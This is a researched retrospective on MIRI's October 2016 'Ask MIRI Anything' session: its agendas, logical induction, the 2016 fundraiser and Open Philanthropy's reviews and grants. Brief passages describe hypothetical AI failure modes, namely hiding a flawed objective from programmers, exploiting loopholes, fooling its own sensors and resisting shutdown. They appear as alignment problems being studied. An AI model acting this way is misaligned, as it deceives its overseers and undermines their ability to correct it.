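# MIRI's "Ask MIRI Anything" session of October 2016 and what became of its claims

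## MIRI in October 2016: its research, its fundraiser and the question session

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. On 12 October 2016, five of its staff spent a day answering questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The session, called "Ask MIRI Anything" (AMA), took place in the last weeks of a fundraiser and some weeks after Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000 and a critical review of its research. The staff wrote about what they hoped to work out, how much they planned to grow and what would make them lose faith in the work. Their answers can now be compared with ten years of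 later events.

### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to how to make such AI safe, which it then called the "Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival, and it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

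MIRI turned to technical research in 2013 under Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a strategy post, MIRI (2013) explained that it had previously done research, offered rationality training and run the Summit, but would now do only research. It had moved the training into a separate organisation, sold the Summit to Singularity University and taken its present name. The sale and the change of direction were connected. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, in mid-2012 the institute provisionally decided to cut outreach when it agreed to negotiate over the Summit.

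MIRI said it was doing less outreach because it doubted that more would achieve much, and because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige, had begun to do the same work. Within research, it chose mathematics over strategic studies of how AI might develop. Good strategic work was hard to buy because few people could do it, whereas a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. As evidence, MIRI mentioned that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog. That is weak support for such a large change, but the change cost little at first, since workshops were about $5,000 each and MIRI was not sure it would hire anyone.

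MIRI hired two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) again left most public outreach to others. Rob Bensinger, the research communications manager, estimated by eye that by October 2016 the staff were spending roughly six hours on research for every hour on outreach.

### The alignment problem and MIRI's two agendas

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its operators intend. MIRI's writers used the word in slightly different ways. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) used it for the whole problem of building advanced AI that has good outcomes in the real world. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, the executive director from 2015, described the aim as ensuring that when advanced AI systems arrive, "we also know how to point them in useful directions". MIRI had in mind artificial general intelligence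 (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across most domains at least as well as people.

Part of the difficulty is saying what one wants. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined a team that asks an advanced system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. An objective written in the obvious way could reward a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, which the team might welcome, but it could also reward a plan to spread robotic laboratories that run experiments fast and badly damage the biosphere. A more capable system makes this problem worse because it is better at finding loopholes. A system that can represent its programmers' beliefs also has a reason to hide any flaw in its objective from them, because if they repaired the flaw, its current objective would go unmet.

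MIRI's older programme, the agent foundations agenda, dates from late 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make an agent that helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns reliability, under the name highly reliable agent design (HRAD): the search for a complete and principled description of good reasoning and decision-making. Their model was computer chess. No machine can search every possible game, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of trees of moves and backtracking, and without those concepts it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, and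 they wanted it before anyone built the machine. They picked out four gaps in existing theory:

- **Realistic world-models.** The standard mathematical models place an agent outside its environment, exchanging signals with it. A real machine is a part of the world it has to learn about.
- **Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent must work out what would happen if it acted otherwise, but a deterministic program will only ever take one action. Suppose it plays against an exact copy of itself a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the copy is bound to make the same move.
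- **Logical uncertainty.** This is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but are too costly to work out. Someone may know every part of an elaborate machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. Logical induction, MIRI's new result of September 2016, belongs here.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot compute in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs some other ground for trust. The natural argument (my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound) leads to contradictions in formal logic.

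The authors chose these topics because they thought that people could make progress on them immediately, that few others were working on them, and that leaving them for AI systems to solve later would be unsafe.

The newer programme, the machine-learning agenda, began in May 2016, when MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. It started from the possibility that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the day. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) frames the question as how to ensure that such systems "robustly act as intended". The agenda lists eight problems, most of them about systems that carry out limited tasks and do not try to reshape the world. One is how a system can notice that its training has left a case open. For example, a cooking robot's training might not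 settle whether to cook the cat when the fridge is nearly empty. A robot that detects ambiguity would stop and ask, while one with what the agenda calls conservative concepts would assume that cats are not food, since that is the safer mistake. Another problem is how to give a system goals about the world rather than its own sensors, so that a machine told to put a strawberry in a room cannot succeed by fooling its camera. The rest include limiting side effects, getting a system to stop when a job is done well enough, and removing any incentive to resist being switched off.

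MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between its machine-learning and agent foundations programmes. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the machine-learning agenda would help more if advanced AI came fairly soon and grew out of current methods, while agent foundations made fewer assumptions about when or how it would come. Both were quite different from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a proposal that researchers at Google and OpenAI had published that summer, which focused more on present-day systems. MIRI (2016) made this difference part of the case for its work, writing in its August strategy update that without MIRI the most long-term and least understood parts of the problem would be almost entirely neglected.

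### The 2016 fundraiser

MIRI was funded mainly by private gifts. Grants made up $167,000 of the roughly $1.6 million it received in 2015. In 2016 it replaced its usual summer and winter fundraisers with a single one, which ran from 16 September to 31 October. MIRI (2016) set three targets for it. Raising $750,000 would let MIRI carry out its growth plans, if somewhat cautiously, $1 million would let it take more uncertain bets on hiring, and $1.25 million would let it grow faster than it expected while keeping at least a year's expenses in reserve. It did not think money beyond that would change its plans for 2017 much.

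MIRI planned to expand its research team. It had seven technical research staff, not counting Soares, whose job was mainly administrative, and two more researchers had agreed to join. It eventually wanted between 13 and 17. At that size, its budget would be between $3 million and $4 million, up from $950,000 in 2014 and about $1.75 million in 2016. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, told the forum that most of the coming hires would be researchers, and that after the two who had already signed, he hoped to find people for the machine-learning side. MIRI began the fundraiser with enough money for about 14 months.

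When the fundraiser closed, 251 donors had given $589,248, about $160,000 below the lowest target. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) offered two explanations: donors were waiting for the end of the year, or support was falling. MIRI leaned towards the first, and later gifts were consistent with it, closing the gap by 22 December. During the shortfall, MIRI could not afford to take on all the candidates it wanted for three-month trials. It estimated that another $75,000 a year would pay for about one extra trial over 18 months.

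MIRI called this its second-biggest fundraiser to date, which is accurate but somewhat flattering. Soares (2015) reported that the summer 2015 drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, and a winter drive brought the total for the two to about $960,000. Before the Open Philanthropy grant, MIRI's income for 2016 stood at $1.23 million on 11 November, well under its budget. Fundraising recovered the following year, when MIRI (2017) reported that its drive raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors.

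### The question session

MIRI (2016) opened the thread on 11 October and invited people to leave questions in advance. The staff began answering shortly after ten the next morning, Pacific time, and signed off at 10:55 that night, promising a few more replies the following day. Soares had already taken questions alone on the same forum in June 2015, days after becoming executive director, in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*.

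This time MIRI named five people on its blog. Soares, also the agent foundations agenda's main author, took many of the questions about strategy and the disagreement with Open Philanthropy. Bourgon answered questions about hiring and what MIRI would do with a successful result. Bensinger answered questions about outreach, OpenAI and whose values an AI should serve. Taylor, a research fellow and the machine-learning agenda's main author, spoke for that agenda. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a research associate, took technical questions and gave his own view of what MIRI was good for.

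Yudkowsky was not on the list, but people asked whether he was writing a book with the podcaster Sam Harris and whether MIRI shared his view that few animal species have experiences. His colleagues replied, so the thread gives his opinions only second-hand.

People posted questions as forum comments, and the staff replied underneath. Outsiders joined in too, including one who noted that he did not work for MIRI before giving his thoughts on animal welfare. The thread that MIRI (2016) started has 77 comments, including a question passed on from Facebook. When someone asked why MIRI had not gone to Reddit for a larger audience, Bensinger answered that effective altruists already shared much of MIRI's background knowledge and style of thinking, and that a general audience would need more basic explanations. The questions do show that familiarity, since several were about particular papers or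 points in Open Philanthropy's review.

Other questions were about MIRI as a workplace. Bourgon reported that full-time staff averaged 40 to 50 hours a week, though he put little weight on the figure. Soares thought the year's biggest mistake had probably been spending too much time writing up results and proposals. A lawyer suggested the legal system as a source of human values for AI to learn from. Someone adapted an old internet riddle and asked whether MIRI would sooner prove one horse-sized duck AI friendly or a hundred duck-sized horse AIs. The reply began with a joke, followed by a serious explanation that MIRI did not really think in terms of proving an AI friendly. A few hard questions drew no reply in the thread: how MIRI's plans dealt with deliberate misuse of AI, what it would do if it had credible evidence that Google would build AGI within five years, and what it would do if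 strong AI were clearly a year away and the problem still unsolved.

MIRI openly tied the session to its fundraiser. The opening post listed MIRI's "funding gap" among the subjects, and the sign-off pointed readers to the fundraiser. Soares had also posted a longer appeal for donations on the forum shortly before, which announced the AMA as part of the same effort. Everyone answering had a stake in what readers concluded and could choose what to answer. Claims that outsiders couldn't check, such as Bourgon's remark that MIRI had "pretty good relationships" with many of the leading AI teams, therefore deserve somewhat less weight.

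But the need for money also pushed the staff to be specific, because donors want to know what a gift will buy and how they could tell if it had been wasted. The staff therefore stated many expectations in their answers, including a research team twice the size within a year or two, serious progress on named problems within five years, and even percentages for how other researchers would receive a new paper. Later events can contradict these expectations, whatever the motive for stating them.

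Some answers also went against MIRI's interest. When asked how a layman should judge the work, Bensinger listed evidence on both sides. He included that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found some preliminary results unimpressive, and that MIRI's work on decision theory had no significant public endorsement from leading decision theorists. Effective altruists value candour, so even this may have helped the appeal a little. Still, it was odd to volunteer this to possible donors with less than three weeks of the fundraiser left, and it makes the rest of what he wrote that day easier to take seriously.

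## What the staff said about their research, and how it fared

### Working as if computing power were free

Most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that does something useful. Taylor said in the thread that MIRI's researchers instead asked, "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" X might be unlimited computing power or an extremely powerful learning system, and they worried much less about whether the answer would be practical to run. Taylor said a good MIRI researcher takes a vague philosophical problem, isolates a part that can be stated mathematically, and works out which desirable properties a solution can have at once.

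Soares had described the same habit in 2015. He imagined having vast computing power and a very simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and asked what he still wouldn't know how to do. He thought there was quite a lot. Suppose the program starts with a model of the world made of atoms, and its programmers tell it to value carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Later it arrives at a better model, in which atoms have nuclei. However fast the computer is, somebody has to ensure that the program now counts nuclei with six protons as carbon. Otherwise it may decide that none of them is "true carbon" and search the universe for some.

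Two people in the thread assumed that MIRI wanted to prove an AI safe. Benson-Tilsen answered that its researchers used proofs mainly to show that particular proposals have flaws. He said one could probably prove some statistical facts about a real system, such as that a component's error rate shrinks towards zero under certain assumptions. He thought the harder job was working out what properties an aligned system should have. Soares was not sure what "provable AI" would mean, and doubted that the builders of AGI could prove anything substantial about how well it would work in practice. MIRI wanted systems whose way of reasoning is "principled and understandable". The misunderstanding is easy to forgive, because several MIRI papers are about programs that prove theorems about themselves. But those programs are simplified models of reasoning, and nobody at MIRI was offering them as proof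 that a real system would be safe.

The person who asked about provable AI also wanted to know how anyone would choose the right goal for it. Soares said he worried more that scientists would learn to build misaligned AGI well before they could build aligned AGI. When someone else asked whose values an AI should learn, given that the members of ISIS are human too, Bensinger said the first systems should have limited abilities and modest goals, and should leave such questions open. For the very long run, he found Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition plausible but very difficult to implement. The idea is that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. Bensinger would include even extremists, partly because more knowledge might change their minds, and partly because excluding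 one group would give others reason to fear they were next. On animals, he was "pretty sure" that everyone at MIRI valued all sentient life, but they disagreed about which species are sentient. He regretted the phrase "human interests", which is also in the title of MIRI's main agenda. Very little of the research depended on these answers.

### Five open problems

When someone asked in June 2015 what MIRI hoped to achieve in five years, Soares named "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideally intelligent agent. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and it assumes that the agent stands outside the world it is studying. Soares wanted a version without that assumption, so that one would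 at least know how to build a safe AI by brute force. He named five open problems on the way there:

- reasoning well, given enough time, under logical uncertainty
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a score for each outcome
- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world (the diamond problem)
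- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners

He said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In October 2016 he told the forum that Scott Garrabrant had since developed logical induction, and that it was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of the five, though he did not say which. Bourgon added that Garrabrant had come up with logical induction on his walk to work.

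### How logical induction works

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement it follows from, and every true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for rules that a reasoner with limited time could follow instead. Their construction is a kind of stock market with four parts.

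1. **A slow source of proofs.** Each day a mechanical process adds some theorems to a growing list. On day *n*, for example, the list might hold everything provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most *n* characters.
2. **Prices.** Each day the market gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%.
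3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders to buy and sell. It has to be efficient, which here means that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. **Exploitation.** On any day, one can value a trader's holdings in every way that is consistent with the theorems on the list. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

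A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. That is the whole definition.

The digits of pi illustrate what this definition implies. Suppose the market has to price claims that ever more distant digits are 7s, long before anyone can compute those digits, and the price keeps coming back to 15 cents. A trader can sell one share at 15 cents, wait until the list of theorems settles the digit, and then sell another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, ten sales bring in $1.50 on average and cost $1.00 in payouts, a profit of 5 cents a share. Because the trader has only one bet open at a time, its losses in a bad run are limited, while its profits grow without limit. It would therefore exploit the market, which the definition rules out. If the price kept coming back to 5 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying. Prices for distant digits must therefore settle close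 to 10 cents, and each stays there until someone computes the digit and the price goes to $0 or $1. This assumes there is no quick way to predict the digits. If there were, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect that too.

Such a market does not obviously exist, because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. Logicians can write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, the market cannot settle at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget, merges them into one large trader, and finds prices from which that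 trader cannot profit.

The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a method like this. Garrabrant and colleagues designed theirs to have two of them, that a computer can carry it out and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and then proved that ten more follow. These proofs are their main argument that the definition captures something real about good reasoning. However, the method is inefficient and has no way to prioritize questions. The theorems also guarantee good prices only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

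### Trusting one's later self

Self-trust was probably the most important of the ten for MIRI, because it bears on Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor. Roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that its market will later price a claim above 95 cents, then on that assumption it prices the claim today at about 95 cents or more, even if the claim looks unlikely now. It treats its own later confidence as good evidence.

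Benson-Tilsen pointed out in the MIRI thread that the same principle fails for proof. A system that proved "If my future self proves A, then A is true" for every A would be inconsistent. Suppose A is 0 = 1 and the future self uses the same axioms. The system can already prove that 0 = 1 is false, so the principle would let it prove that its future self will never prove 0 = 1. This amounts to proving that its own axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that. The principle works if one replaces "proves" with "assigns high probability to" and "true" with "probably true".

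The weaker version also handles paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents. Given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, and a logical inductor prices it very low. Given that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor prices the sentence at roughly 50 cents. The theorem allows for this by slightly blurring the threshold.

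Soares's count of "two (maybe three)" seems fair, as long as one keeps the "maybe". The problem of logical uncertainty was to find reasoning that is good given enough time, and "Logical Induction" provides that. On the problem of smarter reasoners, the self-trust theorem is a real advance, though it covers only one special case, a reasoner's own later states. Decision-making is most likely the "maybe". Benson-Tilsen reported that some model agents using logical inductors learn sensible beliefs about their own actions, but the paper contains no method for making decisions.

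He also said the result made him more confident in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and its way of tackling vague problems, and that five years without results of this calibre would have made him lose confidence in the approach. But he said the result itself was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level" and not terribly useful in isolation.

### A forecast about the paper's reception

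One person asked for "crisp predictions" of how the logical induction paper would be received. A staff member gave a 70% chance that, among machine-learning researchers who consider AIXI a useful theory and spend a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40% would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The staff member also predicted that about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesian probability and Gödel's incompleteness theorem would think it quite an interesting result, but admitted that these numbers might seem timid.

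The forecasts are specific, but checking them would mean finding researchers who like AIXI, making sure they had spent two hours on the paper, and asking them to compare the two. Nobody seems to have done so. The forecaster based the claim about machine-learning researchers on personal experience of liking AIXI but finding gaps in it, and on conversations with others who liked it. The evidence for the claim about mathematicians was a warm response from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a discussion on the blog *n-Category Café*. All of this came before the forecasts, so none of it can confirm them. The machine-learning forecast also leaves out researchers with no interest in this kind of theory, whom the forecaster did not expect to win over, so even if correct it would be little evidence of what the wider field thought.

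Bensinger told the forum that MIRI was submitting the paper for publication. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared in July 2017 at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Researchers have since used the idea mainly to produce more theory. MIRI (2018) reported that Vanessa Kosoy had adapted the method to ordinary sequence prediction, which has nothing to do with logic, and listed further results about logical inductors. People who study idealised reasoning still refer to the work. Nobody appears to run a logical inductor inside a working AI system, as one would expect from the authors' own verdict on its practicality.

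### The machine-learning agenda

The other half of MIRI's programme went much worse. One questioner asked why an institute that chose neglected problems was moving into machine learning. Taylor replied that the particular topics on the agenda were quite neglected, though others might get to some of them later anyway. Taylor also argued that if AGI came soon, there would be less safety research in total, so work aimed at that case was worth more. Machine-learning systems were also concrete and therefore easier to think about, and good early papers could give other researchers something to build on.

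Taylor and the other planners based the agenda on a scenario that the paper does not state. They asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This was not a forecast; Taylor agreed with Open Philanthropy only that there was a more than 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. A comment under Soares's fundraising post, *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, called the scenario "relatively pessimistic" because it left little time for alignment research and assumed technology not much more principled than that of 2016. The 20 years end in 2036, but the assumption about technology has been right so far, since the most capable systems of 2026 are products of deep learning.

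MIRI also came to give the scenario more credence. In April 2017, its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that the staff now thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, and that they gave more weight to its resembling present-day machine learning. This strengthened the case for the agenda while work on it was dwindling.

In the same post, MIRI scored each area of research from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress") and listed the scores beside earlier predictions. It added scores for 2017 the following year. The table gives the progress score, with the prediction in brackets.

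| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning from inside an environment | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | no score (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | no score (1) |

MIRI counted most work on the machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification, the only two areas where progress in 2016 fell short of its predictions. Logical induction accounts for much of the high scores in the other areas. MIRI scored its own work, and gave more weight to the largest single result in an area than to the number of results. Its 2018 review renames logical uncertainty "embedded world-models" and Vingean reflection "robust delegation", and lists the 2016 prediction for both as 3, while the 2017 post lists 5 and 1 respectively.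 The 2018 review also omits error tolerance and value specification.

In a personal post, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor (2017) explained what had gone wrong. Bensinger (2017) listed the post among that month's research updates in *June 2017 Newsletter*. Taylor wrote that the main trouble was that the problems were very difficult. The team had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. They usually argued that a problem was solvable because an existing approach had a flaw and humans somehow manage better, but this turned out to be a poor guide. With logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers had felt strongly beforehand that a solution ought to exist, and they knew roughly what it would look like. For a problem such as giving a system goals about the world rather than about its sensors, it was not clear that there was any mathematical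 statement to prove. Taylor's one concrete line of work, on how a system can notice that its training has left a case open, now looked like a dead end, though Taylor was not highly confident of that.

Taylor also admitted in the post to having "mostly" worked on other things while officially leading the agenda: logical induction around September 2016, then the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then a different problem about induction, then strategy. Taylor thought this had been the right use of the time, but conceded that it made "the official story somewhat misleading". The AMA was part of that story, since its opening post had announced that half the research team had started work on the new agenda. Taylor was describing only one person's work, and the others may have done more. Still, donors who read the thread in October 2016 would have imagined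 much more work on machine learning than the agenda's lead was doing.

Taylor and LaVictoire left MIRI soon afterwards. MIRI announced their departure in its July 2017 newsletter, along with the arrival of four full-time researchers, and said that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat". In its review of the year, MIRI confirmed that it had cut back the agenda. It still considered the agenda's problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. It said that the agenda's researchers had left on good terms for other projects, and that their departure was the main reason it had spent less than planned in 2017. By then MIRI was putting much of its effort into new research that it kept private.

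MIRI's explanation is consistent with Taylor's, but it leaves out how little time the lead researcher had spent on the agenda. A year in which that person worked mostly on other things is fairly weak evidence that the problems were intractable, and better evidence that MIRI's theorists, including Taylor, did not much want to work on them. Taylor admitted to strongly preferring theory to experiment, and these problems had turned out not to suit pure theory.

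## The dispute over whether the research was worth funding, 2016 to 2017

### Open Philanthropy's review

The public argument in October 2016 was mostly about agent foundations, because that was the half of MIRI's programme that Open Philanthropy had examined. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about programs that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

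Nobody had yet written up logical induction, which MIRI considered its best work. MIRI wanted to keep the result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it, and no outside academic judged it. The funder had also asked for papers by newer staff, to see what an extra hire might contribute. These arrangements were sensible, but they meant that the outside academics did not see MIRI's strongest work.

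Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It thought the reviewed work, taken together, was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

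One exception was a paper in which Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar considered a program that may replace itself with a new version, but only after proving that the new version is safe. No consistent logic of the kind such a program would use can prove that everything it proves is true, so they arranged the programs in levels. A program that can check *n* generations of successors approves one that can check *n* − 1, and so on down. Each level requires one more assumption about the existence of certain enormous infinite sets. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and called the result "an important milestone". One of the advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but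 rated it less promising than usual as safety research because real AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

The other two papers with published reviews did worse. One gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. An adviser objected that it only guaranteed the probabilities a system would eventually assign, so a system could meet the standard while currently treating a statement it had never proved as certain. This adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. The other paper was about learning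 to make predictions when the correct answers may arrive after long delays. One outside reviewer found gaps in its proof, which MIRI answered with a clarification. Another thought the paper added very little to what was known, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave $500,000. It was unsure of its own judgment because few people were qualified to assess the work, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and thought its senior staff deserved something for the time they had put into the review. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but decided against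 it mainly because of its doubts about the research. It also worried about MIRI's manner, which it believed had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Open Philanthropy thought any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year was defensible, so the amount was partly a signal. It expected to renew the grant once, but said it was unlikely to keep renewing it after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

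### What the staff said in the AMA

When someone in the thread asked for the main points of disagreement with the funder's advisers, Soares replied that this was "itself currently one of the points of disagreement". He thought much of the disagreement came from different mathematical intuitions that neither side could yet put into words. He named one disagreement, with Christiano, about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a principled understanding of how it does its abstract reasoning. Soares and Christiano both thought this largely explained why they worked on different things, but some of the other advisers did not see it as central.

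Soares also took some of the blame. When asked about MIRI's mistakes that year, he said he had overestimated how many concepts he shared with the funder's staff and had wasted a lot of time as a result. His account of why the conversation went badly is believable, but a donor can't tell from it whether the research would have looked better if the conversation had gone well.

Bensinger's list of evidence for a layperson was more useful, partly because it separated the question of whether MIRI had chosen the right problems from whether it was making progress on them. On the choice of problems, he mentioned that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was interested in value learning, bounded rationality and corrigibility (making a system accept correction), and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind had worked together on corrigibility. However, the funder's advisers didn't think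 logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection were likely to matter for safety. On progress, he listed the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar, a paper at a leading AI conference, and Scott Aaronson's good opinion of logical induction. Most of the outside interest he cited on the first question was in topics other than HRAD, where most of MIRI's work had gone. Bensinger did not point this out, but Dewey did the next year.

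### Gregory Lewis and the $1,000 bet

The toughest questions came under Soares's fundraising post. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, had missed the AMA and put his objections there. He could accept that MIRI might be working on the wrong problem, because in such an obscure field it made sense to fund several approaches. He worried more that the research was not very good. He thought the graduate-student comparison was unfair, given how the papers had been selected, but he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing than MIRI had received. The funder had hired academics and spent 100 hours on the agenda, and both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before.

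Soares attributed much of the verdict to inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. He wrote that MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade and deliberately chose topics that looked unimportant or intractable to academics. He agreed that the two weaker papers were easy, and one proof had taken less than a week. The hard part, he said, had been Scott Garrabrant's discovery that a good reasoner about mathematics must both respect logical relations and learn from observed patterns, and that the obvious ways of getting each ability rule out the other. Each paper formalised one ability, and separating them had led to logical induction.

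Lewis replied that weak research was a much better explanation than inferential distance. If even Dewey could not follow the case after all that effort, he wrote, MIRI began to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He also thought that sending easy papers to a funder that wanted to know about technical quality was a surprising error. He added that the bloggers praising logical induction were already close to MIRI. That was true of Qiaochu Yuan, who wrote the discussion on *n-Category Café* and had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013, but not of Aaronson, who had never worked with the institute.

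Soares answered that he had warned the funder. Before the reviews, he had given the paper on delayed answers an 8% chance of getting a "good" from outside reviewers, and the one on logical relations 20%. He meant that these papers showed little about MIRI's ability. He believed the funder's staff took him to mean that the outside reviews would show little, and went on giving weight to their own advisers' reviews. He had also submitted a paper on game theory, which he gave at least a 40% chance, but it did not meet the funder's other criteria.

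The forecasts are in an appendix to Soares's comments on the reviews. He correctly expected reviewers to complain that the paper on delayed answers ignored standard simplifications. But he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, the one that impressed people, only a 10% chance of being rated "good". The forecasts show that he was not making excuses afterwards. They don't settle the argument with Lewis, because reviewers would be unimpressed both by weak papers and by good ones that take years of background to understand. Telling these apart required a strong researcher from outside MIRI's circle to take the time to understand MIRI's best result and then say what it was worth.

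Lewis had meanwhile bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would rate MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI.

### The grants of 2017 and after

Lewis lost because in October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was not far below the figure it had rejected in 2016. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. By the time of the 2017 grant, it had also made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large sum would look like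 an endorsement.

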